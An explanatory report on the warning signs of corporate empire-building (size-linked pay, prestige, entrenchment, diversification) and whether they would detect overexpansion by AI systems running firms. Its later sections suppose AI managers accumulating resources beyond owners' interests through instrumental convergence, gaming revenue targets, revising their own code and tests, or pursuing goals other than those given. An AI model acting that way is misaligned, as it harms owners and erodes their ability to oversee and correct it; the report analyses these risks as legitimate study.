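# Would the warning signs of corporate empire-building still work in a firm run by AI?

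## What empire-building is and what its warning signs measure

In corporate finance, empire-building means growing a firm, or keeping resources inside it, beyond what benefits its owners. The owners are the people the firm exists to serve, usually its shareholders. An empire-building manager may be hardworking and honest, and the firm may report a profit every year, but the last stretch of growth costs the owners more than it brings them.

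The idea belongs to a wider theory of agency problems, which arise when someone who decides for others has different interests from theirs. Shareholders of a large company leave its decisions to managers who usually own a small fraction of the shares. A manager therefore bears little of the cost of a bad decision and may gain a private benefit that the owners do not share, such as a grander title or a safer job. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined agency costs as the losses that come from such conflicts. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, writes that the manager in their model could take more attractive perquisites, or work less hard, than outside shareholders would want. He finds that picture too narrow for a large corporation, where managers also choose the investments. An executive can lose far more of the owners' money on an unnecessary refinery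 than on an expensive office.

### Surplus cash and the pull towards growth

Economists judge whether a firm has grown too far by using the cost of capital, which is the return owners could earn elsewhere at the same risk. A project should earn at least that much. Suppose the return is 10% a year, and a project turns $100 million today into $108 million in a year. The accounts will show a profit of $8 million, but $108 million a year from now is worth only $108 million ÷ 1.10, or about $98 million, today. The project's net present value (what its proceeds are worth now, minus what it costs now) is about minus $2 million, and the owners would have done better to take their money back.

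*Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) built on that comparison. It defined free cash flow as the cash left after a firm has funded every project with a positive net present value. (Accountants often use the phrase more loosely, for operating cash minus capital spending.) By Jensen's definition, the firm has no good use for this money, so the owners should get it through dividends or share buybacks.

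Jensen argued that managers have reasons not to hand spare cash over to shareholders. A payout reduces the resources they control, and so their power. It also makes them more likely to need money for the next project from outside investors, who will want to inspect the plans. Growth tends to bring executives higher pay, and it creates posts into which a firm can promote its middle managers, which matters wherever promotion is the main reward. So managers keep the cash in the firm, and because the good projects are already funded, it goes into poor ones or is lost to inefficiency. Jensen favoured debt as a remedy because lenders who do not get their interest can take the firm to bankruptcy court, whereas managers can go back on a promised dividend.

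Jensen's main case was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and in 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, 28% of the total for the top 200 firms in a business magazine's survey. By then consumption had fallen, and the industry had more refining capacity and larger reserves than it needed, but the companies kept exploring heavily. According to estimates he cites, what they found was worth from under 60 cents to 90 cents for each dollar they spent. They also bought businesses outside their industry. Mobil acquired a retailer, and Exxon acquired a manufacturer and an office-equipment company. When oil companies announced between 1975 and 1981 that they would spend more on exploration, their share prices tended to fall, whereas investors usually welcomed such announcements from industrial firms.

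This is better evidence of waste than of motive. Jensen himself blamed the acquisitions' failure partly on bad luck, such as the collapse of the minerals industry, and partly on the managers' lack of expertise outside oil. An executive who expected oil prices to keep rising would also have drilled, even without wanting a bigger company.

Stulz points out that the argument also applies only to firms whose existing assets generate a great deal of cash and which have few good opportunities to invest it. A firm with plenty of good projects can use its cash well, and a firm with little cash has to go to investors and submit to their scrutiny. These conditions are not rare, though. DeAngelo, Kahle and Skinner, in *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* (2025), report that firms at the stage when companies distribute cash dominate the public stock markets, measured by value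 or by earnings.

Before Jensen, William Baumol also doubted that managers pursue profit above all. In 1958 he proposed that large firms maximise their sales, subject to earning some minimum acceptable profit. According to *The correspondence between Baumol and Galbraith (1957–1958)* (Chirat, 2020), one of his reasons was that a firm's size directly affects its managers' pay and the range of activities they control.

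### Eight warning signs, of three kinds

Bebchuk and Grinstein (2005) observe in *Firm Expansion and CEO Pay* that nobody can directly see which decisions about size would maximise a firm's value, so boards depend on information from the executives whose judgement is in doubt. Owners and boards therefore have to look for indirect signs. The table groups eight of these signs by whether they show a manager's reason to expand (motive), what the manager does with resources (conduct) or harm to the owners (loss).

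| Warning sign | Kind | What an outsider would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Pay that rises with size | Motive | A contract or pay history that follows sales or assets |
| Perquisites and outside honours | Motive | Company jets, awards, seats on other firms' boards |
| Takeover defences and investments only the incumbent can manage | Motive | Rules that make a hostile bid expensive; projects that depend on one person's skills |
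| Signs of overconfidence | Motive | Forecasts that keep turning out too high; large bets on the manager's own judgement |
| Unrelated diversification | Conduct | Purchases in industries where the firm has no experience |
| Retained surplus cash | Conduct | Cash that accumulates with no good project to match it |
| Growth that continues after owners object | Conduct | Expansion that goes ahead despite shareholders' votes or public letters |
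| Spending that earns less than the cost of capital | Loss | Returns on investment below what owners could earn elsewhere at the same risk |

Takeover defences fit this scheme awkwardly because adopting one is an act. They count as signs of motive here because they show that the manager may be seeking entrenchment, which means making oneself costly or difficult to replace. They do not themselves enlarge the firm. Overconfidence is more a mistaken belief than a desire, but it counts as a motive because it also explains why someone expands.

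The reason for sorting the signs comes out most clearly in a small model. Suppose a firm invests an amount *I* now and receives *f(I)* in a year, with each extra dollar bringing in less than the one before. If the cost of capital is *r*, the owners want the manager to maximise

*f(I)* / (1 + *r*) − *I*

which means investing until the last dollar returns exactly 1 + *r*. Now give the manager a private benefit worth a fraction *b* of whatever the investment produces. The manager maximises

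(1 + *b*) *f(I)* / (1 + *r*) − *I*

and, if the firm has the cash, stops only when the last dollar returns (1 + *r*) / (1 + *b*). With *r* at 10% and *b* at 5%, that comes to about 1.048. The manager will accept projects that earn 4.8%, less than half of what the owners could get elsewhere.

The formula doesn't specify what *b* is. It could be pay, standing among other executives, or a safer job. It could also be an honest mistake, since a manager who overestimates the proceeds of every project by 5% solves the same equation and builds the same surplus plant, believing that the owners will gain. A decision-maker with no salary or vanity who wanted the proceeds for some further purpose could also make the same investments. An outsider who studied only the investments would see the 4.8% in all of these cases, but the pay contract alone would reveal only the manager whose *b* is pay.

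So a sign of motive tracks one particular reason for expanding. When that reason is present, the sign is valuable because a board can spot it before the manager has spent anything, and because it points to something the board can change, such as the contract. When the reason is absent, not seeing the sign proves little, since the same spending can have another cause. Signs of conduct and loss depend less on knowing the cause, which also makes them harder to interpret. A large cash balance may be ordinary prudence. Poor returns may be bad luck, as they partly were for the oil companies, and they show up only after the money has been spent.

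An observer can learn a lot about managers' conduct without learning their motive. In an older study, Gordon Donaldson examined 12 large American firms and concluded, in a passage that Jensen quotes, that their managers were maximising "the aggregate purchasing power available to management for strategic purposes". This does not settle whether the managers wanted that purchasing power for the salary, for the status, or because it is useful under almost any strategy.

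### Firms run by AI

In this report, an AI-run firm is one in which AI systems make most decisions about spending, hiring and strategy, whoever legally owns it. The Institute for Autonomous Companies uses a similar definition in *What We Mean by Autonomous*, where AI systems handle strategy, resource allocation and governance, but people may still set the objectives and step in when something exceptional happens.

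*What fully automated firms will look like*, which the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes the extreme case, a firm in which every worker and manager is an AI. Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A central "mega-Sundar" sends out specialised copies, takes back what they have learned, and might justify spending $100 billion a year on computing for its own deliberations. Patel gives the sketch only a 25% chance of being roughly right. He argues that such a firm would have no internal agency problem, because every employee would work only towards the company's profits. But he expects the agency problem between the firm and its shareholders to get worse, because the AIs in charge would know everything about the business, while shareholders would know roughly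 what they know now, which he considers close to nothing.

Patel also expects such firms to grow much larger than today's, because copies of one AI can coordinate so easily. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, likewise suggest that the obstacles that limit the growth of human firms, such as slow communication and a dislike of work, may not hold back AI. If they are right, the size that best serves the owners would be larger, so great size alone would not show that an AI-run firm was empire-building.

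Several scholars already analyse AI systems with the tools economists developed to study managers. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies the economics of agency problems and the common law of agency to these systems. Hadfield and Koh compare specifying what an AI should pursue to writing a contract, which can never cover every contingency, and conclude that, with AI systems, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

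An AI might want a larger firm as a final goal, meaning for its own sake, or as an instrumental goal, meaning because size helps it get something else. Human managers can want size in either way, since they may enjoy running a large company or may only want the salary that goes with it. The role of profit can also change. Baumol first treated it as a constraint on the pursuit of sales and then, in a 1962 model that Chirat describes, as a means of making sales grow faster.

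The Institute for Autonomous Companies argues in *The Agency Cost Collapse* that the warning signs economists developed for human empire-builders would have almost nothing to detect in a firm run by AI, because an AI agent has no career or status to advance and so "does not empire-build". The opposing view is that an AI without those motives could still accumulate resources, because resources help with almost any final goal, a claim known as instrumental convergence.

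## Pay and prestige that rise with firm size

Pay is the human motive for empire-building that outsiders can check most easily, because listed American companies publish what their chief executives earn. It is also the motive that an AI most obviously lacks. How much this should reassure owners depends on how pay distorts decisions and whether the same distortion could arise without a salary.

### How extra pay can outweigh a loss

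A chief executive who owns shares in the company loses money when a decision hurts the other owners, and that discourages bad deals. But if running a bigger company also brings higher pay, the executive has something to set against the loss. Bebchuk and Grinstein wrote down the point at which the two balance. Suppose the executive holds a fraction *α* of a company whose shares will be worth *W*₀ if nothing changes. An expansion would change the owners' return by *ρ* (a *ρ* of −0.02 means that they lose 2%) and would raise the executive's later pay by *C*. The executive gains from expanding if

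*C* + *αW*₀*ρ* > 0

Here *αW*₀*ρ* is what the executive makes or loses on the shares. Owners want the expansion only if *ρ* is above zero. When *ρ* is exactly zero, the executive breaks even on the shares and still collects the extra pay, so expanding is already attractive. Only a loss to the owners can cancel the extra pay, which means that the executive's break-even *ρ*, equal to −*C* / (*αW*₀), is negative whenever growth raises pay. (In the original, *C* also varies with the owners' return. A fixed sum keeps the arithmetic simple.)

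An executive who owns 1% of a $10 billion company holds $100 million in shares. If the executive expects $1.5 million in extra pay from making the company bigger, the break-even return is −1.5%. At that return, the extra pay exactly offsets the executive's $1.5 million loss on the shares, while the owners as a group lose $150 million. Any expansion that costs the owners less than that leaves the executive better off.

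The largest loss the executive will accept is *C* / *α*, whatever the company is worth. With a 1% holding, each dollar of extra pay can justify $100 of losses to the owners. With 5% it can justify only $20, so the same $1.5 million would make a loss of up to $30 million acceptable. A larger holding weakens the distortion but does not remove it as long as growth still raises pay. *Executive Compensation*, a survey of the research by Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter (2017), similarly notes that an executive's pay is usually a small fraction of the firm's value, whereas badly structured incentives can easily destroy amounts orders of magnitude larger than that pay.

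Giving executives shares, the usual remedy, can itself reward growth. Bebchuk and Grinstein imagine a chief executive who receives 1% of the company's shares at the start of each of two periods, and who can double the number of shares by issuing new ones to buy another business. If the purchase happens before the second grant, that grant contains twice as many shares as the first. The executive ends up with 50% more shares than without the purchase, and comes out ahead unless each share loses more than a third of its value. Few grants would grow in such exact proportion to the company, but the example shows why it matters whether a contract specifies a number of shares or a percentage of the company.

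### What happened to executives who expanded

Large companies pay their chief executives more, but that alone does not show that boards reward growth. A company that was already large when it hired its chief executive may have paid more to attract a better one. Or it may have become large because its shares did well, in which case the executive earned the raise. Bebchuk and Grinstein therefore tested whether chief executives who had held the job for at least three years and had enlarged their companies earned more than others with the same tenure and stock returns. Their data cover pay from 1997 to 2002 at roughly 500 American companies each year.

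They paid particular attention to the number of shares, because a company can grow by issuing shares to buy another business without making its existing shareholders any richer. Chief executives whose companies were in the top quarter for growth in the number of shares over the previous three years earned about a third more than those in the bottom quarter, with single-year estimates from 29% to 47%. In the top quarter, the number of shares had grown by at least 14% to 20%, depending on the year, while in the bottom quarter it had shrunk by at least a few percent. The pay gap was about a fifth for growth in sales per share and about a quarter for growth in assets per share.

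Executives' pay rose when their companies grew but did not fall when the companies shrank. Bebchuk and Grinstein also split shareholders' returns into share-price gains and dividends, and found that later pay rose with share-price gains but generally not with dividends. In their 34 regressions on this, dividends had a significant positive link with pay in three and a significant negative link in three. Executives therefore could not expect higher pay for returning surplus cash to shareholders, which Jensen thought they should do.

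Some of the correlation between share growth and executive pay could come from generous stock compensation rather than empire-building. Companies that pay their employees in stock issue more shares, so a firm that was generous with stock at every level would show both share growth and a well-paid chief executive. Bebchuk and Grinstein adjusted for industry and compared each executive's pay with its level three years earlier. Most of the correlation remained, though they accept that a hidden common cause is hard to rule out completely.

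They also warn that their results do not show that boards set pay badly. A board that bargains hard for shareholders might still pay more after the company has grown, because the job now calls for stronger incentives, or because the executive is now more expensive to replace and more attractive to other employers. A raise at that stage may be good for shareholders, even though the prospect of it has already biased the executive toward growth. Pay that rises with size is therefore evidence that an executive has a motive to expand the firm, but little evidence that the executive acted on it.

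Acquisitions are a sharper test because they enlarge a firm at a known date and share prices quickly show how investors judge them. Bliss and Rosen (2001), in *CEO compensation and bank mergers*, studied American banking between 1986 and 1995, when the industry had too much capacity and mergers were frequent. Mergers raised chief executives' pay, mainly because they made the banks larger, and pay generally rose even when the acquirer's share price fell. Executives with more stock-based pay made fewer acquisitions, as we would expect if a larger *α* restrains them.

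Harford and Li (2007), in *Decoupling CEO Wealth and Firm Performance*, found something similar outside banking. They compared each acquiring chief executive's wealth a year before and a year after the deal in 370 mergers of listed American companies from 1993 to 2000, according to the University of Washington's *CEOs reap financial benefits from mergers regardless of stock performance* (2007). Where the acquirer's stock did badly, it trailed the market by about 52%, yet three-quarters of the chief executives of those companies still ended up richer because of new grants of stock and options. The new grants made up for the executives' losses on their old shares, so *αW*₀*ρ* in the condition above was no longer much of a deterrent. The exception was companies with stronger boards, where chief executives' pay still suffered when the stock did.

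*Decoupling CEO Wealth and Firm Performance* also reports that chief executives received no such reward for large capital expenditures. A new factory makes a company bigger just as an acquisition does, so boards in the 1990s may have been rewarding deals more than size.

Later evidence weakens the case further. In *Acquisitions and CEO Compensation Changes*, Bargeron and Denis (2021) studied American companies from 1993 to 2018, counting acquisitions worth at least 5% of the acquirer's market value. Up to 2005, chief executives' pay grew by 8.4 percentage points more in years with such an acquisition than in other years. From 2006 the difference disappeared. Bargeron and Denis attribute this to a decline in acquisitions paid for entirely in the acquirer's stock, the only kind that had been associated with higher pay. These fell from 23% of acquisitions in the earlier period to 6% in the later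 one.

Bargeron and Denis offer a harmless explanation for the raises that did occur. Shareholders who sell their company for the acquirer's stock have reason to worry that the stock is overpriced. An acquiring chief executive can reassure them by taking more pay in the same stock, but will want more pay in total to make up for the added risk. The raises fit this account, since they were larger at riskier acquirers and for chief executives who had previously had little money tied to the share price. Bargeron and Denis found no link between the raises and poor corporate governance. By contrast, earlier work by Grinstein and Hribar, which they summarise, found that chief executives with more power collected larger bonuses for acquisitions from 1993 to 1999, and that the bonuses were unrelated to how well the deals turned out.

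So an investor who now treats a raise after an acquisition as a sign of empire-building may be relying on a pattern from the 1990s. But Bargeron and Denis looked only at acquisitions, so other kinds of growth may still raise pay.

The same incentive may exist in organizations without shareholders. In *Are Bureaucrats Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?*, Boyle and Rademaker (2016) studied the chief executives of 69 city and district councils in New Zealand between 2006 and 2010. Councils have no share price, so they measured the burden on residents by local taxes and new borrowing per head. Chief executives earned more where this burden was heavier. When spending on staff was separated from other spending, it accounted for the whole link. Pay had no significant relation to new car registrations, a rough measure of the local economy.

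Boyle and Rademaker cannot rule out that more complex services justified both the extra staff and the extra pay. They lean towards empire-building, partly because higher spending on staff was followed by higher turnout at local elections. Turnout tends to rise when incumbents are unpopular, which suggests that residents did not much value what the extra staff did. This evidence is very indirect, but the case is also useful because nobody can own shares in a council. Its chief executive therefore has an *α* of zero, and the condition shrinks to *C* > 0. Any growth that raises pay is attractive to the chief executive, whatever it costs the residents, and restraint has to come from the elected councillors who approve the budget.

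### Prestige and perquisites

Money may not be the main thing executives get from expansion. Avery, Chevalier and Schaefer (1998), in *Why Do Managers Undertake Acquisitions?*, followed chief executives who made large acquisitions between 1986 and 1988. Their pay grew no faster than that of executives who made no acquisitions. This was true whether or not the deal enriched shareholders or took the company into a new industry.

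Much of the apparent conflict with the other studies may be due to what Avery and colleagues counted as pay. According to Chicago Booth's *Building an Empire*, their figures covered salary and bonus, and they had no data on holdings of stock and options. The gains that Harford and Li, and Bargeron and Denis, later found came largely from stock and option grants. An executive could therefore have gained from a merger in ways that Avery and colleagues couldn't see.

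Executives who made acquisitions did gain seats on other companies' boards more often than those who made none. According to Chicago Booth, 41% of the 131 acquirers gained at least one outside seat between 1986 and 1991, and 19% lost at least one. Among the 215 executives who made no acquisitions, 27% gained a seat and 31% lost one. Acquirers were also less likely to be replaced, though that concerns job security more than standing. Chevalier reasons that companies offer seats to people whose ability the business world respects, so the number of seats is a rough measure of prestige.

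An outside board seat gained after an acquisition is a very rough sign of empire-building. An executive who has just combined two companies has gained useful knowledge and contacts, and another board may want that experience. The executive would then have earned the seat through skill, and might have made the acquisition purely because it was a good one. Ambitious people may also both buy companies and collect directorships, without the purchases causing the invitations. Chevalier says that researchers need to learn how boards choose outside directors and how much chief executives value the seats.

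Prestige probably attaches to size more readily than to good judgement, because size is easier to see. Anyone can look up a company's sales or headcount, but finding out whether its last acquisition earned the cost of capital takes years and a lot of accounting. Chicago Booth notes that executives rarely boast about shrinking their business empires.

In principle, prestige affects the decision to expand in the same way as pay. Suppose the executive in the earlier example would give up $500,000 for the standing that comes with running the larger company. The private gain from expanding is then $2 million instead of $1.5 million, and with a 1% holding, the loss to owners that the executive would accept rises from $150 million to $200 million. In practice, outsiders don't know the $500,000 figure because it isn't in any contract, and the executive may not know it either.

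Perquisites are non-cash benefits of a job, such as a company jet or a lavish office. They are more visible than prestige because they leave invoices, but they are less closely linked to growth, since a chief executive can order a jet without first enlarging the company. A large company can still afford the jet more easily. At $5 million a year, it would use up 5% of a $100 million profit but only 0.05% of a $10 billion profit, which few shareholders would notice.

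Perquisites are hard to interpret even when the figures are public. The same jet may save an executive many hours and also fly the family on holiday, and the invoice does not separate the two uses. Trends are also hard to read. Edmans and colleagues describe the increasing "use or disclosure" of perquisites, and a company that reports more of them may only have become more open. They count hidden pay among the findings that suggest executives extract more than their work is worth, but they conclude that no single theory explains executive pay. They also think it is extraordinarily difficult to establish the effects of a pay contract, because boards design contracts around features of the firm and the executive that researchers cannot observe. If the effects of salaries are this hard to establish, even though researchers can measure salaries, then estimates of how prestige affects a firm's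 investments deserve very little confidence.

### The objective in place of the pay contract

An AI that runs a firm collects no salary and owns no shares, but somebody gives it an objective, and that objective may include size. For example, Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, announced in July 2026 that it would buy a small software or e-commerce business for up to $1 million and put an AI in control of its pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). People would keep only the legal and regulatory duties. The aim was to double the business's revenue within six months.

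By November the company had bought three small digital businesses. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that a network of AI agents called Steve was running them, while a human owner set the direction and approved the most important decisions. Monthly revenue had risen by 127.7% at one business and was 3% below its level at the time of purchase at another, while the third was too new to judge. Skyfall AI's own announcement also gives the results as revenue, with no profit figures.

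A firm can double its revenue and leave its owner worse off. Consider a hypothetical subscription business that takes in $20,000 a month. Its only cost is advertising, and each extra dollar it spends brings in fewer new customers than the last.

| Advertising per month | Revenue per month | Left for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| $5,000 | $30,000 | $25,000 |
| $10,000 | $36,000 | $26,000 |
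| $15,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 |

The owner does best by spending $10,000 on advertising. An AI told to double revenue has to spend $15,000, and the last $5,000 brings in only $4,000. It overspends because its target includes the $4,000 in revenue but not the $5,000 spent to get it, even though the AI has no use for the money and no wish to run a larger business. If it were told to maximize revenue while keeping profit above some minimum, it would go on past $40,000 until profit fell to that minimum. Baumol thought in 1958 that large human firms behaved this way.

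A more careful owner might tell the AI to pursue both profit and growth. Suppose it scores each expansion by the change in the owners' wealth plus some weight *λ* times the added revenue, *ΔR*. It will then expand if

*λΔR* + *W*₀*ρ* > 0

which is Bebchuk and Grinstein's condition with *λΔR* where the extra pay used to be. There is no *α*, because the score counts the owners' wealth in full. If a dollar of added revenue counts for as much as 50 cents of the owners' wealth, the AI will accept a loss of up to $150 million in order to add $300 million of revenue, which is the same loss that $1.5 million of extra pay made acceptable to the human executive. If the score counts revenue alone, *W*₀*ρ* drops out, as it does for the head of a New Zealand council. No loss to the owners is then too large until the AI reaches a spending limit or a person who can refuse.

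A revenue target can make sense. In a young software business, customers who cost more than they pay this year may be profitable for many years afterwards. Revenue is also easy to check, which suits a company that wants to show what its product can do. A public goal of doubling revenue doesn't prove that the AI ignores costs, either. Skyfall AI says that Steve simulates its options before acting, and that it would weigh both sales and costs when comparing, for example, a cheap advertising campaign that attracts few buyers with one aimed at people likely to pay. The results Skyfall AI announced give revenue but not costs, so they cannot show whether Steve overspent. For now, the claim that a size target would distort an AI's decisions rests on simple arithmetic and on the assumption that the AI actually pursues its target.

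The assumption matters because it changes what an owner ought to inspect. A board can read a human executive's pay contract and work out roughly what growth is worth to that executive. An AI has no such contract, so the owner has to ask much the same questions about its objective and the measures used to judge its progress. Bebchuk and Grinstein found that executives were not rewarded for paying dividends, and an AI scored on its revenue or bank balance is not rewarded for returning cash either. Benchmarks that rank AI agents by the money they end up with have the same gap. Bebchuk and Grinstein also found that executives' pay was not cut after their firms shrank. A plain revenue target is harsher, because it penalises an AI for closing a product line that loses money.

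Edmans and colleagues observe that any contract with strong incentives tempts people to manipulate the measure it relies on, but they add that this does not make such contracts worse than having none. Both points also apply to an AI. An AI that must double its revenue could sell at a loss, or discount annual subscriptions heavily to raise revenue this quarter by reducing it in the next three. But an owner cannot avoid the problem by giving the AI no objective, because it would then have no basis for choosing between plans.

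In some ways the AI's objective is easier to deal with than a pay contract. The owner can rewrite it without negotiating, and the AI cannot threaten to leave for a rival that pays better. The objective can also be more visible. Skyfall AI said it planned public dashboards showing each business's goals, measures and decisions. Its software checks every proposed action against a set of rules, then allows it, allows it and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. An owner could, for instance, allow refunds of up to $30 without approval. Such rules catch a large mistake better than gradual overexpansion, because a business can grow too far through thousands of small purchases, each within the limit.

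Reading the objective once is not enough, either. Steve revises its own code, instructions and tests as it learns, and it follows rules it has picked up from experience as well as those the owner wrote. Skyfall AI says that the owner keeps control of the goals and permissions, but the system can get better at meeting a goal in ways the owner did not foresee, even if the goal's wording stays the same. An AI may also have learned to pursue something other than what its instructions say, and Hadfield and Koh worry about not knowing what these systems optimise. A pay contract has a similar weakness, since it leaves out everything an executive wants besides money, but board members know from a lifetime's experience what people tend to want.

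Pay that rises with firm size still has some value as a warning sign if it goes to the person who writes the AI's objective. That person has the usual reason to ask for growth, and an AI that faithfully carries out the request will build the empire for them. Their pay contract is therefore worth reading.

The signs of prestige work less well. Outside board seats and industry awards have no obvious counterpart for an AI, which has no later career that a reputation could help, and software has no use for a company jet. The closest equivalent to a perk is perhaps computing power, but more of it also helps an AI do its job, so a large computing bill is weak evidence of self-indulgence. The closest equivalent to a board seat is a second company to run. Skyfall AI has set aside $2 million to buy five more startups for Steve. If developers expand the use of the systems that report the fastest revenue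 growth, systems that grow firms too far could spread, even if prestige doesn't motivate any of them.

The absence of honours and luxuries around an AI is no evidence that its firm is the right size, unless the AI has learned to imitate human status-seeking from its training text, as some AI systems may have.

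## Entrenchment and career security

An executive who cares little about pay or prestige may still want to keep the job, and expanding the firm can help. Some kinds of growth make the executive harder to replace. They can also protect the executive's career by making the firm less likely to fail.

### Making the firm depend on its manager

Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, describe how managers can use the owners' money to make themselves costly to replace. They imagine a railroad that has plenty of spare cash and is run by the best chief executive available. The owners would be better off taking the cash as dividends, but the chief executive spends it on upgrading the railroad, because railroad skills are worth more to a company with more money invested in railroads.

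Suppose the upgrade costs $100 million and would bring in profits worth $95 million today under the present chief executive, but only $70 million under the best available replacement. Even if the present executive stays, the owners lose $5 million. Once the company has spent the money, the board can't get it back, so replacing the executive would cost the company $25 million more than before. If the executive can bargain for a tenth of that, in salary, perks or freedom to choose projects, the upgrade is worth $2.5 million to the executive. That brings the shareholders' total loss to $7.5 million, of which an executive who owns 1% of the shares would bear only $75,000.

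The general version works in the same way. Let *m* stand for the incumbent's skill at managing the investment and *n* for the best replacement's, with *m* greater than *n*. An investment *I* produces profits worth *mB(I)* under the incumbent and *nB(I)* under the replacement, and each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The incumbent owns a fraction *α* of the firm and can bargain for a share *k* of the gap between the two profits. (The original allows a more general link between pay and the gap.) The incumbent then maximises

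*α*[*mB(I)* − *I*] + (1 − *α*)*k*(*m* − *n*)*B(I)*

The square brackets contain the firm's value before the manager's pay, and the rest is the manager's extra pay, minus the part that comes out of the manager's own shares. At the level of investment that maximizes the firm's value, spending a little more hardly changes that value but still widens the gap between the manager and a replacement, so the manager invests beyond that level. The excess investment disappears if the replacement is just as skilled (*n* = *m*), if the board concedes nothing to a manager who is hard to replace (*k* = 0), or if the manager owns the whole firm (*α* = 1). Shleifer and Vishny stress that the waste can be very large even when the manager gains little.

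An investment entrenches a manager only if it is hard to reverse, like a specialised plant that the company could resell only at a large loss. Hiring more workers doesn't, because a successor can fire them. People lower down can entrench themselves too. Shleifer and Vishny mention a secretary who keeps files in a system that nobody else can follow. Managers can also make agreements that rest on their personal word instead of a written contract, so that the firm risks losing valuable employees or suppliers along with the manager. The film director Steven Spielberg threatened to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, its chief executive, left.

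The model predicts several observable signs. Entrenching managers should put money into the businesses they know best, even when this is unprofitable, and should prefer informal understandings to written contracts. Their acquisitions should often lower the acquirer's share price, because the managers are willing to overpay with other people's money to secure their own jobs. Selling a division should almost always raise the seller's share price, because a manager usually gives one up only when somebody else can run it better. The worst diversification should come from firms that lag behind their rivals or operate in declining industries. For example, an executive with a marketing background becomes less valuable when the firm needs to cut costs, but can become more valuable again by buying a company with established brands, where marketing matters.

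These predictions make the direction of growth hard to interpret. A star performer expands the existing business and a struggling one moves into a new business, but an honest manager might have good reasons to do either. Shleifer and Vishny accept that most investments that build on a manager's strengths probably benefit the owners. They also concede that a simpler explanation, that managers choose these projects because they enjoy them, would be extremely difficult to disprove. Avery and colleagues found that chief executives who made acquisitions were less likely to lose their jobs, which fits the entrenchment theory, but Chicago Booth describes this finding as preliminary.

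### Buying safety

Shareholders can spread their money across many companies, but a chief executive usually has one job. In *Risk Reduction as a Managerial Motive for Conglomerate Mergers*, Amihud and Lev (1981) proposed that managers buy unrelated businesses to reduce their "employment risk", the danger of losing their job or the reputation that goes with it.

Suppose two unrelated businesses each have a 10% chance of a disastrous year, and either could cover the other's losses. If one buys the other, the combined company fails only if both have a disastrous year together, which has a 1% chance. The chief executive's job is now much safer. The shareholders gain little, because they could have bought shares in both businesses themselves, and they lose if the company overpaid for the acquisition.

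Amihud and Lev found that merger data fitted their proposal. But Lane, Cannella and Lubatkin (1998), in *Agency problems as antecedents to unrelated mergers and diversification*, re-examined the same 1960s data, added data from the 1980s, and found no support for the proposal in either period. They also did not find that closer monitoring by owners changed what managers did.

*Playing it Safe?* (Gormley and Matsa, 2014) used a better test. During the 1980s, many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes and usually replaces them, so the laws made managers' jobs safer. Each law covered companies incorporated in the state, wherever they operated. Gormley and Matsa could therefore compare protected and unprotected companies that were in the same industry and had their headquarters in the same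 state.

After a law passed, the protected companies' share prices became about 5% less volatile and their cash holdings rose by 13%. They also made 27% more acquisitions than comparable unprotected companies. Two-thirds of the extra acquisitions took them into new industries, and they tended to buy large businesses with strong cash flows. On average, an acquirer's shares fell 1.2% relative to the market when it announced a deal. Managers who increased their acquisitions were less likely to lose their jobs over the next ten years.

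Gormley and Matsa found that protected companies with above-average debt made 30% more diversifying acquisitions, while those with below-average debt made no more than before. The increase also came from companies with weak cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy, which paid for the deals largely with their own shares. More cash and more unrelated acquisitions resemble the behaviour Jensen described, but if his explanation were right, the extra deals should have come mainly from companies with plenty of cash and little debt. The increase was strongest where the chief executive was under 55 and so had more of a career left to protect.

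These results complicate two of the usual remedies for empire-building, debt and share ownership. Debt makes bankruptcy more likely, and share ownership ties more of a manager's savings to one company. Gormley and Matsa found the extra acquisitions only where managers owned a larger part of the company than usual, so share ownership, meant to counter one reason to expand, had strengthened another.

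Managers can also make a firm safer without making it bigger. *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe* describes managers who moved into safer lines of business and withdrew from riskier ones, with no significant change in their total investment.

### Managers who would rather not grow

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) had already studied the same takeover laws in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* and found little sign of expansion. They followed individual manufacturing plants. Two plants in New York face much the same local economy, but if one's parent company is incorporated in Delaware and the other's in California, a new Delaware law protects only the first company's managers.

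Protected companies closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones. Both yearly rates, normally about 9% for closures and nearly 7% for openings, fell by about 2 percentage points. The two changes roughly cancelled out, so the companies' size did not change significantly, and capital spending did not change either. Wages rose by about 1% for production workers and 4% for white-collar workers, while productivity and profitability fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that many managers prefer a quiet life, without the conflict of closing a plant or the effort of starting one. The only active empire-building they found was in head offices and similar units, where employment rose by roughly a tenth.

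Gormley and Matsa say earlier research missed the rise in acquisitions because of statistical errors, such as controlling for company characteristics that the laws themselves might have changed. But they don't dismiss the quiet life. Companies with little debt, or whose managers owned few shares, tended to become less profitable after the laws passed, as we would expect if their managers had stopped trying so hard. The effect of job protection may therefore have depended on how much managers stood to lose if the company got into trouble.

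Aggarwal and Samwick (2003), in *Empire-Builders and Shirkers*, questioned whether managers typically want to invest too much at all. In their model, a manager receives a fraction *α* of the firm's profits and also gets a private benefit *B* from each dollar invested. For an empire-builder, *B* is positive. It is negative for a manager who dislikes the extra work of supervising another project. If *I*₀ is the investment that would be best without any agency problem, the manager chooses

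*I* = *I*₀(1 + *B*/*α*)

With *α* at 3%, a private benefit of 0.3 cents per dollar is enough to make the manager invest 10% too much, and a private cost of the same size makes the manager invest 10% too little.

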